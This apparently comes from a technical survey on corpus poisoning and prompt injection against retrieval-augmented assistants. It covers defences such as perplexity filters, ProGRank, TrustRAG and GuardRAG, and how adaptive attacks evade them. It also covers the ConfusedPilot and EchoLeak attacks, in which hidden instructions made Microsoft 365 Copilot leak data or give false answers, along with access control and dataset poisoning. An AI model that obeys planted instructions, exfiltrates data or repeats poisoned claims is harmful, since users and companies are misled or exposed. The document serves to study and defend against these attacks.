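A text has a perplexity of 30 if the language model gives every word in it a probability of 1/30. Qian tested a filter that flags texts with a perplexity above 50, a cutoff that about 95 per cent of clean passages stay below. It caught 94 per cent of the texts from Joint-GCG, whose perplexity averaged 156, but only 9 per cent of the texts from Qian's SilentRetrieval. SilentRetrieval was an adaptive attack, since it had used the same cutoff while writing its texts.

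A stricter cutoff would not help much. When Qian capped perplexity at 30, the planted texts' average fell below that of clean passages, and the attack still succeeded for 49 per cent of questions, down from 58. A filter that strict would probably discard many clean passages. Human readers did only a little better than the perplexity filter, flagging 15 per cent of SilentRetrieval's texts as suspicious, compared with 7 per cent of clean passages.

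### Unstable scores and internal activations

Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, look for texts whose high scores are fragile. Their system hides about a tenth of a passage's tokens at random and randomly disables parts of the retriever. It repeats this 20 times, and each time it computes the gradient $g_r$ of the retrieval score with respect to a small set of the retriever's parameters. One of its two measures of stability is

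$$\mathrm{Rep} = \frac{\big\lVert \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r} g_r \big\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r} \lVert g_r \rVert^2}}$$

where $R$ is the number of runs. The measure equals 1 when all the gradients agree. Suppose a passage owes its score to one optimised string, and the random changes disable that string in two runs out of four. If the gradients are 2, 2, 0 and 0 in the same direction, their mean is 1 and the denominator is about 1.41, so the measure falls to 0.71. ProGRank lowers the scores of unstable passages, mainly those near the top of the ranking.

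Without a defence, three gradient-based attacks succeeded on an average of 76 to 91 per cent of questions, depending on the question set. With ProGRank, none succeeded, as judged by a language model. Attacks aimed at ProGRank succeeded 2 to 3 per cent of the time, but the paper gives little detail of how they worked, so it is hard to tell how strong they were. Each question also had only 50 clean passages to retrieve from.

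ProGRank would probably do little against a planted text that contains no optimised string. For example, the score of a plain planted sentence saying that the bridge opened in 1948 should be about as stable as that of a genuine one. Yin and colleagues don't claim that every planted text is unstable.

RevPRAG, a method from 2025, analyses the generator's activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another. Its advantage over the other filters is that it doesn't depend on how the attacker got the text retrieved. A fluent text with a stable score might still put the generator into an unusual state. But a passage that corrects something the generator learned in training might do the same, and an attacker with a copy of the generator could look for planted texts that don't have this effect.

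### TrustRAG and CamoDocs

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first removes suspicious clusters of passages, then uses a language model's internal knowledge to identify malicious passages and resolve contradictions. The first stage suits PoisonedRAG, whose texts for a question all resemble that question and make the same false claim, so their embeddings lie unusually close together.

*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes planted texts that avoid this trace. The texts for one question lie further apart and don't contain the question. In tests published in August 2026, the researchers planted ten texts per question and compared the attack with older ones against seven defences, using five generators, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude-Haiku-4.5.

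On HotpotQA, CamoDocs succeeded for 55 to 63 per cent of questions on average across the seven defences, compared with 43 to 46 per cent for PoisonedRAG. About half of this lead came from one simple filter, which removes any passage that contains the user's question almost word for word. On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, where the main comparison covered only the three open models, CamoDocs did worse than PoisonedRAG, averaging 25 to 35 per cent compared with 42 to 46 per cent. Avoiding the traces seems to have made the texts harder to retrieve or less persuasive.

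The table shows attack success rates on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B as the generator.

| Attack | Texts per question | Filter for copies of the question | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 10 | 8% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG | 1 | 6% | 30% |
| CorruptRAG | 10 | 7% | 8% |
| CamoDocs | 10 | 75% | 29% |

CamoDocs did much better than PoisonedRAG against TrustRAG, and most of the gain came from spreading the texts apart. But in all nine combinations of open model and question set, a single CorruptRAG text succeeded more often against TrustRAG than ten CamoDocs texts, presumably because one text can't form a cluster. An attacker who knows that a filter looks for clusters may therefore be able to evade it by planting fewer texts, without a new optimisation method.

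TrustRAG was still the strongest of the seven defences against CamoDocs, and limited the attack's success rate to between 8 and 29 per cent on HotpotQA across the five generators. But it also removes documents when there is no attack. Jung and colleagues tested this on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events, which a generator can't answer from memory. TrustRAG removed 91 per cent of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29 to 6 per cent. The same generator scored 3 per cent with no documents. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell only from 49 to 44 per cent, but the generator could answer 37 per cent of those questions without retrieval.

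Adjusting how tight a cluster must be before TrustRAG removes it never raised accuracy on NeoQA above 13 per cent. This suggests that the second stage causes much of the loss, since a model that knows nothing about an event has no good basis for judging passages about it. A company's internal documents are more like NeoQA than HotpotQA in this respect.

CamoDocs texts have an average perplexity of about 400, eight times the cutoff in Qian's test. None of the seven defences in the main comparison measures perplexity, though a perplexity filter would probably catch most of these texts. Combining filters can therefore make attacks harder, but SilentRetrieval plants one fluent text per question, which would probably pass both a perplexity filter and a search for clusters.

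### GuardRAG

GuardRAG, published in October 2026, also looks for clusters, but its designers did test it against attackers who knew about it. The system described by Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by similarity. It then scores every group $C$ of at least three passages:

$$S(C) = r \cdot \log(|C| + 1) \cdot \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

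Here $r$ is the similarity between the question and the centre of the group, and $\sigma$ is the average distance of the passages from that centre. The system removes the group with the highest score.

Suppose the passages about the bridge form two groups, both with $r = 0.8$. Five planted texts with $\sigma = 0.10$ score 14.3, and three honest passages with $\sigma = 0.30$ score 3.7, so the system removes the planted texts. If the attacker spreads the planted texts out until $\sigma = 0.40$, their score drops to 3.6, and the system instead removes the honest passages and leaves the generator with the planted ones.

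The table shows results on HotpotQA with Llama-2-13B and five planted texts per question. Accuracy is the share of responses under attack that contain the correct answer.

| Attack | Success without GuardRAG | Success with GuardRAG | Accuracy with GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, unaware of the filter | 77% | 6% | 88% |
| Texts split into groups of three and two | 76% | 6% | 88% |
| Texts chosen using feedback from the filter | 77% | 23% | 64% |

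The attack was nearly four times as successful when the attacker knew the filter, though GuardRAG still prevented most of the damage. In the strongest test, the attacker chose five texts from only 15 candidates, so a longer search might do better. The tests did not include TrustRAG among the other defences or CamoDocs among the attacks.

GuardRAG never removes a group of fewer than three passages, so an attacker who plants only one or two texts may escape it. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method is weak when few planted texts are retrieved. It can also remove honest sources that agree with each other. When the researchers added paraphrases of correct passages to a clean corpus, GuardRAG removed 36 per cent of the clean passages, and accuracy fell from 90 per cent on the original corpus to 72 per cent. Extra correct texts made PoisonedRAG much less effective in RAG Security Bench,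 but a filter of this kind can wrongly flag them as an attack.

### Errors that a defence prevents and introduces

Attack success rate can also hide errors that the defence itself causes. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) had a system answer each question four times, once for each combination of clean or poisoned corpus and defence off or on. They kept the attacker's answer and the generator the same across all four.

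Let $r$ be the share of answers that count as giving the attacker's answer, with $c$ for the clean corpus, $p$ for the poisoned one, 0 for no defence and 1 for the defence. On the poisoned corpus, the defence prevents the attacker's answer for a share $P$ of questions and introduces it for a share $J$. Then

$$P - J = r_{p0} - r_{p1}, \qquad H = r_{c1} - r_{c0}$$

where $H$ is the change that the defence causes when there is no attack. An ordinary comparison of success rates gives only the difference $P - J$.

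On 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted text each, an adapted version of TrustRAG prevented the attacker's answer for 20 questions but introduced it for 20 others, so the system gave the attacker's answer to 60 questions with or without the defence. On the clean corpus, adding the defence increased the number of answers matching the attacker's by 12. With five planted texts per question, the defence prevented the attacker's answer for 65 questions and introduced it for one, reducing the total from 96 to 32.

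These counts come from string matching. Dahal and Xiong read the 40 changed answers from the test with one planted text and confirmed 16 of the preventions but only six of the introductions. In the other 14 supposed introductions, the system mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it. TrustRAG therefore helped on balance, but it also caused six new errors. A filter might cause such errors by removing the passages that support the correct answer and leaving the planted one.

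The scoring rule also changed which defence ranked first. The table shows results for 100 questions from Natural Questions, with one planted text each. For the last column, a language model judged whether the response endorsed the attacker's answer.

| Defence | String matching | Judged endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 42 |
| RobustRAG with keywords, adapted | 42 | 20 |
| TrustRAG, adapted | 46 | 7 |
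| A warning in the prompt about unreliable evidence | 70 | 55 |

RobustRAG comes first by string matching and TrustRAG by judged endorsement. The warning made matters worse by both measures.

In a check against human reviewers, the judge reached a verdict on only 69 of 95 responses, and 64 of those verdicts matched the reviewers'. On 200 clean HotpotQA questions, it reached no verdict on whether 147 of TrustRAG's answers were correct, compared with 80 without a defence. Some of TrustRAG's low score may therefore reflect vaguer answers, which mislead fewer people but are also less useful.

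### What an evaluation has to state

A success rate means little unless the evaluation states what the attacker knew. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out from the system's responses. The random changes in ProGRank could meet this standard if the system draws new ones for every question, but RAGSentinel's default model doesn't because it is publicly available. The evaluation should also name the exact component the attacker prepared for. Qian adapted SilentRetrieval to a reranker, which raised the share of questions with its planted text in the top ten from 73 to 79 per cent. That test covered only the smallest of three rerankers, so it doesn't show how well the larger ones would resist the attack.

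The number of planted texts matters just as much. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that looks for unusual gaps between retrieval scores. On HotpotQA, it caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with one planted text and none of 96 with five, probably because five similar texts fill every retrieved place and leave no gap between scores. Cluster filters have the opposite weakness. Testing only one number can therefore make either kind of filter look excellent, and an operator who combines them still needs to test the numbers in between.

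Clean accuracy should be measured on several sets of questions, including some that the generator can't answer from memory. ProGRank lowered a word-overlap score on HotpotQA from 0.44 to 0.30, but raised the share of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions from 18 to 23 per cent. Either result alone would be misleading about its effect on clean accuracy.

The evaluation should count the errors the defence adds, with and without an attack, and define what counts as an error. Suppose the system answers, "The bridge opened in 1931, although one source gives 1948." GuardRAG's evaluation would count this as a successful attack because it contains the attacker's answer. ProGRank's string-matching rule would not, because the response also contains the correct year.

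## Access control in a workplace assistant

Access control sets rules on who may read and write which data, whereas a filter measures something about the text itself. Companies already have such rules for their files, and an assistant that answers employees' questions has to work within them. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, runs inside Microsoft's office programs and answers from the e-mails and files that its user has permission to open. Two documented attacks on it show what those permissions protect.

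### A false report from a colleague

*ConfusedPilot*, a 2024 study led by researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, assumes the attacker works for the company. It uses the example of a fictional firm with three employees. Alice, a regional manager, writes a true report that jacket sales are rising. Eve, a saleswoman in Alice's division, writes a false report that they are falling and shares it with Alice and Bob. Bob, the sales director, then asks Copilot about jacket sales. Eve can save documents to the shared drive, but she cannot control Bob's question or anyone else's files.

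The false report alone didn't work well. Copilot described both reports, named their authors and linked to them. The researchers call this a failed attack, because Bob would notice the contradiction and question Eve's document. But they don't discuss a fault in the answer they print, which combines the revenue figures from Alice's report with the falling percentages from Eve's, all under Eve's name. Unless this is a copying error in the paper, Copilot produced a combination of figures that neither document contained.

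The attack worked once Eve's report also contained instructions to Copilot. Depending on the instructions, Copilot answered from the false report alone, left out the link to it, or refused to answer. When the researchers tried each attack separately, it took between 74 seconds and 12 minutes to change Copilot's answers, and longer when there were more documents on the subject. Eve didn't need to read those documents. When she could open only half of the 500 true ones, the first attack still worked, but it took about ten minutes instead of six or seven.

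Copilot also kept using documents after their owners deleted them, because it searches an index that Microsoft updates only at intervals. Eve's report affected answers for about 42 seconds after she deleted it, even though its link no longer worked. A legitimate document remained usable for nearly three minutes after deletion. An owner who shares a confidential file by mistake and deletes it immediately may therefore still expose its contents through Copilot.

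The study mentions no response from Microsoft. It does observe that vendors of such assistants concentrate on attacks from outside the company.

### An e-mail from a stranger

In EchoLeak, an attack disclosed in June 2025, an outsider only had to send an e-mail to an employee (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). The attacker couldn't query Copilot or open the company's files, but Copilot could read the employee's mail and every file the employee could open. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve the attacker's e-mail, follow the instructions hidden in it and send internal data to the attacker's server, without the employee clicking on anything.

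Aim Labs, the research team of Aim Security, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the international register of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that the flaw had not affected its customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

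EchoLeak was not as new as Reddy and Gujral suggest. They call it the first known case of prompt injection that caused data to leak from an AI system in real use, and say such attacks had until then seemed largely theoretical. But *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Copilot, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which a phishing e-mail made Copilot collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link. Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Unlike the earlier Copilot attack, EchoLeak did not need the user to click a link.

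### The confused deputy

Security researchers call a program in Copilot's position a confused deputy, a term from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. A confused deputy has broad rights, and someone with fewer rights gets it to use them on their behalf. Suppose a compiler may write to a company's billing file but its users may not. A user who names the billing file as the compiler's output file can destroy its contents, because the operating system checks the compiler's rights instead of the user's.

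EchoLeak fits this description closely. The stranger could not read anything inside the company, so they used an e-mail to make Copilot read the files for them. Checking permissions at each retrieval would not have helped, because the employee was allowed to see the files that Copilot opened.

ConfusedPilot takes its name from the same idea, but its attack fits that idea less closely. Eve had the right to share her report with Bob, and Bob had the right to read it, so Copilot exceeded nobody's permissions by quoting it. The instruction to ignore other documents is a closer fit, because Eve had no right to delete Alice's report or hide it from Bob, yet the instruction had much the same effect if Bob relied on Copilot.

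### Instructions and false claims

EchoLeak and the successful attacks in *ConfusedPilot* were indirect prompt injections, a technique Greshake and colleagues demonstrated in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023). In Reddy and Gujral's summary, hidden text on a web page made a chatbot override its system's rules.

*ConfusedPilot* points out that the obvious remedy, stopping the generator from obeying anything it retrieves, would also block some legitimate requests. An employee may ask Copilot to summarise last season's sales by following the company's tutorial on sales summaries, and Copilot can't do that without following instructions in a retrieved document.

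Even if Microsoft overcame this difficulty and stopped EchoLeak, Eve's false claim would still reach Bob. Like the planted text about the bridge, it doesn't depend on instructions. Bob could spot the contradiction only because Copilot had also retrieved Alice's report. If Eve had written about a region nobody else had covered, Bob would have had nothing to compare her claim with. With several false reports, she might also have crowded out the true one, as PoisonedRAG's planted texts did.

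*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* treats data poisoning and texts that carry instructions as separate classes of attack, although both enter while the operator is building the database. A detector of hidden instructions defends against only the second. It can also miss some instructions, and EchoLeak succeeded even though Copilot had such a detector.

### Copilot flaws disclosed in 2026

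Researchers and customers continued to find ways for Copilot to reveal or misuse data.

| Case | How the attacker's text reached Copilot | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| ConfusedPilot (2024) | Shared document | False answer or refusal |
| EchoLeak (2025) | Incoming e-mail | Leak of the user's data |
| CVE-2026-26133 (March 2026) | E-mail or file | Misleading summary, leak of data |
| SearchLeak (June 2026) | Link that the user clicked | Leak of the user's data |
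| Label error (January 2026) | No attacker | Confidential mail in answers |

CVE-2026-26133 most resembles the two older cases. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+28* (2026), hidden instructions in e-mails or files could change Copilot's summaries and lead users to act on them. The GCVE record (2026) lists no known exploitation. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes another set of flaws, CVE-2026-24299, which its author reported to Microsoft in 2025 and Microsoft has since patched.

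Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack in which the instructions arrived in a link rather than a planted document, and one click could expose e-mails, meeting details and company files. The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical. A summary marked as AI-generated in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) describes another flaw of this kind, which Microsoft patched in August. Copilot was still a confused deputy in these cases, but controlling the corpus would not have prevented them.

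The label error was an ordinary programming mistake. Companies can mark e-mails as confidential and set a policy that keeps Copilot Chat from using them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that Copilot Chat still used marked e-mails from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that Microsoft began to roll out a fix in February.

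All the 2026 cases involve data disclosure, and only CVE-2026-26133 also involves misleading content. This may reflect what gets reported more than what attackers can do. A false claim in a shared document doesn't break any of the software's rules, so the vendor has no obvious bug to fix.

### The right to read and the right to write

Companies usually set document permissions to protect secrets, but corpus poisoning depends on who can write documents that the assistant retrieves for other people. A folder that every employee can read and edit may hold no secrets and still be a good place for an attacker to plant text.

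Two sets of rules from the 1970s treat secrecy and integrity separately. The Bell-LaPadula rules protect secrecy by forbidding a program from reading data above its security level or writing to a lower level. The Biba rules protect integrity by forbidding a program from reading data below its trust level or writing to a higher level.

In EchoLeak, Copilot effectively broke the Bell-LaPadula rule on writing by sending the contents of confidential files outside the company. If the firm in Eve's case had adopted the Biba rule on reading, Copilot would have broken it by using a saleswoman's unchecked, false report to inform a director's decision. The shared drive's permissions allowed this because they only controlled whether Bob could open the file.

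### Five passages, four of them forbidden

An assistant that enforces read permissions has to filter out passages its user is not allowed to see, either before or after the search. *VADER* (2026), a paper on filtered search, defines pre-filtering as removing the forbidden vectors and then searching all the rest, and post-filtering as searching everything and then removing the forbidden results.

Suppose the town that owns the bridge uses such an assistant, and a clerk asks what the restoration cost. The system retrieves five passages.

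| Rank | Passage | Score | May the clerk read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractor's invoice | 0.95 | No |
| 2 | Auditor's report | 0.92 | No |
| 3 | Press release | 0.90 | Yes |
| 4 | Minutes of a closed meeting | 0.88 | No |
| 5 | Engineer's estimate | 0.86 | No |
| 6 | Staff wiki page | 0.80 | Yes |
| 7 | Tourist leaflet | 0.74 | Yes |
| 8 | Town newsletter | 0.70 | Yes |
| 9 | Public budget summary | 0.66 | Yes |

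If the system filters after retrieval, it finds the passages ranked 1 to 5, removes four of them and gives the generator only the press release. If it filters before retrieval, the generator receives the passages ranked 3, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Recall, the share of the best permitted passages that the system finds, is 20 per cent in the first case and 100 per cent in the second. Both orders protect the invoice, as long as the system filters before the generator receives any passages.

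Whether the system filters by permission before or after retrieval also matters for corpus poisoning. Suppose any employee can edit the wiki page and someone has put a false cost on it. The treasurer, who may read everything, never receives that page because five passages rank above it. If the system filters before retrieval, the clerk does receive it, because filtering removes the four documents most likely to contradict it and moves the page from sixth place to second. In PoisonedRAG's terms, the retrieved set then contains one planted passage instead of none, and probably fewer correct passages.

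Read permissions can therefore make a planted text more effective against junior staff than against their managers. Filtering after retrieval happens to keep the false page from the clerk in this example, but it is a poor defence because it leaves the generator with only one passage and would not stop a planted text that ranked in the top five.

### The cost of permission-aware search

Large systems build an index so that they don't have to compare a question with every stored vector. The index is often a graph that links each vector to similar ones, and a search follows these links and visits only a small part of the collection. Permissions complicate the search because the user may lack access to many of the vectors it visits.

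Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, express the extra work as an inflation factor:

$$\lambda = \left\lceil \frac{|D_{\mathrm{idx}}|}{|D_{\mathrm{idx}} \cap D_r|} \right\rceil$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{idx}}$ is the set of vectors in the index, $D_r$ is the set that someone with role $r$ may read, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the clerk may read 400 of 10,000 chunks, $\lambda$ is 25, so the system has to fetch about 125 candidates to end up with five permitted ones. This estimate holds only if permitted chunks are as common near the question as elsewhere. In the bridge example, the forbidden documents cluster around the question because they are about costs, so a clerk's search might need many more candidates.

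An operator can avoid the waste by building a separate index for each role, such as clerk or treasurer, but must then store each shared document once for every role that can read it. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the documents into overlapping groups, each with its own index, and copies documents between groups only where the gain in speed justifies the extra storage.

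They tested it on a million Wikipedia entries with 1,000 users, 100 roles and four invented permission structures. The table shows storage as a multiple of the storage for a single shared index, and speed at 95 per cent recall as a multiple of the same database's speed when it filters after the search.

| Permission structure | Share a user may read | Storage, one index per role | Storage, HoneyBee | Speed, HoneyBee |
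|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company hierarchy | 3.6% | 3.5× | 1.4× | 6× |
| Random | 5.4% | 3.8× | 1.9× | 1.3× |
| Job functions, up to 3 roles per user | 12.8% | 7.0× | about 3× | over 2× |
| Job functions, up to 9 roles per user | 28.5% | 7.0× | about 3× | little gain |

The 6× figure applies to a hierarchy in which each user has one role. With random permissions, HoneyBee nearly doubled the storage for a gain of 30 per cent. Users with many roles could read so much that filtering after the search was already efficient. The storage figures for separate indexes are also uncertain, since one index per role took 27 times the space according to the paper's introduction. A separate index for every combination of roles needed up to 408 times the space, which is clearly impractical.

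Han and colleagues report that their own method, VEDA, was 9 to 43 times faster than HoneyBee when each query came from a user with a single role. No independent comparison seems to exist yet. Han and colleagues agree with Zhong, Lentz and colleagues that searching a shared index and then filtering the results is more efficient for users who are allowed to read most of the data.

They also note that removing a role's vectors from one large graph can break the links that searches follow and force the operator to rebuild it. This gives operators a reason to update the index rarely, and infrequent updates kept deleted documents available in *ConfusedPilot*. Checking the few retrieved passages against current permissions just before the generator reads them should prevent most of the exposure from an outdated index, with little extra computation.

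### Filtering by who can write

Both HoneyBee and VEDA enforce the right to read. The same kind of search could also take account of the right to write. For a question $q$ from user $u$, the system would retrieve

$$\text{top-}k \, \{\, d \in D : \; u \in \mathrm{Read}(d), \;\; \mathrm{Write}(d) \subseteq T_q \,\}$$

where $\mathrm{Read}(d)$ and $\mathrm{Write}(d)$ are the people who can read and edit document $d$, and $T_q$ is the group the operator trusts on the subject of the question. If the town trusts only its finance and press offices on costs, the staff wiki drops out because every employee can edit it. The clerk may then receive only the press release and the budget summary. That is less evidence, but none of it comes from the attacker. I expect the search itself to cost little more, since it only has one more condition to check. Deciding whom to trust on each subject would take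 much more work.

Such a rule can't stop a trusted insider. Alice could falsify her own report, and if the sales staff normally contribute to sales reports, Eve is also in the trusted group.

In shared folders, far more people may be able to edit a document than was intended. *ConfusedPilot* describes wrongly set permissions as very common in large companies. A filter that relied on the author's name would miss the unintended editors, so it has to check everyone who had the right to edit the file.

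Incoming mail is even harder to handle because anyone can e-mail an employee. A strict rule would exclude all outside mail, but Copilot could then no longer tell an employee what a supplier had replied. Reddy and Gujral propose separating external e-mails from internal documents in the prompt and telling the model not to follow instructions in the e-mails. They say Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to keep such mail out of some answers, and concede that this makes the assistant less useful.

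Another approach is to let the assistant read the mail but limit what it can do afterwards. Willison observes that attacks like EchoLeak occur wherever a system combines private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. Software outside the model could block outgoing data whenever the assistant has read an external e-mail. The block would have to cover the vendor's servers as well as the employee's computer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research in which the data left from the service itself, where the employer's monitoring might not detect it. Even a complete block wouldn't protect against a false claim in an e-mail, such as the wrong bank account for a supplier.

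Answers that draw on several sources raise a further question, which is how far to trust the result. If each document carries a level of secrecy and a level of trust, a cautious system would label an answer $y$ based on passages $D_q$ as

$$\mathrm{secrecy}(y) = \max_{d \in D_q} \mathrm{secrecy}(d), \qquad \mathrm{trust}(y) = \min_{d \in D_q} \mathrm{trust}(d)$$

An answer based on four audited reports and one incoming e-mail would get the secrecy label of the most secret report and the trust label of the e-mail. If most answers draw on some e-mail, most will get the lowest trust label, and users will learn to ignore it. Labelling each sentence separately would be more informative, but the blended sales figures in *ConfusedPilot* suggest that a single line can mix two documents.

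The label also has to stay with the answer when someone saves it. If Bob, a sales director, copies Copilot's false sales figures into his own document, they will remain there under his name even if Eve deletes her report. A filter that trusts Bob would then admit Eve's claim. To prevent this, the system would have to record which documents each new document drew on. *ConfusedPilot* notes that the effort of managing such labels has kept systems of this kind out of practical use.

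## Provenance: from fixed datasets to the live web

Anyone can publish on the web, so a system that answers from web pages depends more on provenance than one that answers from a shared drive, where a company can limit who writes. Provenance is a record of where a text came from and whether anyone has altered it since. The basic tools come from work on training data, where the problem is easier because a dataset is supposed to stay the same after publication.

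### Pages that change after a dataset lists them

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing copies of the images. Users download the images from those addresses to train a model. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out that the owner of an address can replace the image after the maintainer has listed the address. They call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address.

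An attacker can take over a website without breaking into it, by buying its domain name after the owner stops paying for it and it expires. The table shows how much of four datasets was on expired domains, and how much an attacker could have taken over for $1,000.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
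| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for $60 a year at 2023 prices. A new dataset isn't safe either. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1 per cent of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000.

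To test whether so few images matter, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025 per cent) in a local copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. An attacker can't change the captions, so they replaced images whose captions already named the label they wanted. The model then gave a chosen picture that label 60 per cent of the time. They also bought some of the expired domains, returned no images from them, and logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They checked two datasets for past attacks and found no evidence of any.

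### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia's editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but people train models on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, and the operator of a RAG system may build a corpus from the same files. A false edit that is online when the snapshot process copies the page stays in that snapshot permanently.

Carlini and colleagues call an edit timed in this way frontrunning. Wikipedia takes a snapshot of its English edition twice a month. The process lasts nearly a day and copies the articles in a predictable order at a steady pace, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach article $i$ from the previous snapshot:

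$$t_i \approx t_0 + \big(t_i^{\mathrm{prev}} - t_0^{\mathrm{prev}}\big)$$

Here $t_0$ is the time when the current snapshot starts, and the times marked "prev" belong to the previous one. Most estimates were accurate to within about 30 minutes, and editors took more than an hour to make about a third of their corrections. The researchers calculate from these figures that an attacker could get false edits into a snapshot for 6.5 per cent of English articles. For other languages, the share ranged from about 1 to 25 per cent, with a median of 8.2 per cent.

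The researchers calculated these figures from past edits and changed nothing on Wikipedia. Account blocks and edit rate limits would keep a real attacker far below 6.5 per cent. But corpus poisoning may need only one article, such as the page about the bridge, and an attacker who misses one snapshot can try again at the next.

### Checksums and waiting periods

A checksum stops split-view poisoning. A cryptographic hash function $H$, such as SHA-256, turns a file into a short string, and finding a second file with the same string is computationally infeasible. The maintainer publishes the checksum $h_i = H(x_i)$ of each file $x_i$ next to its address. Anyone who later downloads a file $x'_i$ from that address computes $H(x'_i)$ and discards the file if the result differs from $h_i$. Six of the datasets added checksums after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers.

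Verifying checksums rejects every altered image, including those with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those still matched the originals. Checking would discard 62 per cent of the images still online, many of them probably just resized or saved in another format. A checksum that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that matches it, which is ordinary evasion aimed at the checksum instead of a classifier.

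Checksums can't stop frontrunning, because the official snapshot already contains the false edit and its checksum is correct. The remedy is to require a false edit to survive longer before it can enter the snapshot. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker wouldn't know when to make the edit. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so a false edit would have about a 10 per cent chance (2.5/24) of getting into the snapshot. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. According to Carlini and colleagues, editors would reverse 90 per cent of bad edits if Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day, compared with 50 per cent if it held them for five minutes.

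Both remedies assume that someone is checking the edits, so they are weaker for articles with few readers and for languages with few editors. Random order is also less effective if the attacker has spare accounts to restore a deleted edit.

### When new content is the purpose

A system that searches the live web needs to retrieve updated pages, but a checksum can't distinguish a legitimate update from tampering. Suppose the system has a checksum of a town's page that says a bridge opened in 1931. The checksum will stop matching if an intruder changes the year to 1948, but also if the town adds that the bridge is closed this week, which may be exactly what the user wants to know.

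Carlini and colleagues say that the open web has no trusted original or trusted curator, and that there is no realistic limit on how much an honest page may change between versions. A perturbation bound would therefore be as hard to define for web pages as for planted texts. Delaying the use of new or changed pages would keep out the day's news, and would help only if somebody reviewed the pages during the delay.

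Nobody reviews what a person publishes on their own website. In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes on an article for his site that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, with himself first. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he said that he had cited the results of a contest in South Dakota and that his site gets little traffic. The contest was made up. By the next day, well-known AI products were repeating the claim, according to Jurnalul's *Cum faci AI-ul să mintă*. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, Germain names ChatGPT and Google, and notes that Google's Gemini did not give its source.

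The experiment was a single demonstration on an easy target. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* observes that almost nobody searches for this topic, so one page can dominate it. One planted text was enough because it had no correct passages to compete with. However, Jurnalul reports that the BBC also found people using the technique on health and finance topics, for example to play down the risks of food supplements or to influence answers about pensions.

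Google responded to the criticism by changing its spam policy, which already covered deceiving users and manipulating search systems into ranking a page highly. According to the Turkish site Webmasto's *Google arama sonuçlarında yapay zeka temizliğine başladı*, the May 2026 version adds attempts to manipulate the AI answers in Google Search. Google can demote offending pages or remove them from its index. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites a Cornell Tech paper on why such a rule is difficult to enforce at the source.

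Germain's article was a common type of page, a list that ranks its own publisher first. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that Google's AI answers now cite such lists 38 per cent less, and that 83 per cent of the answers that do use one leave out the brand that published it. These figures don't establish that the new policy was the cause. A publisher can also disguise a self-ranking list by putting it on a site that appears to belong to someone else.

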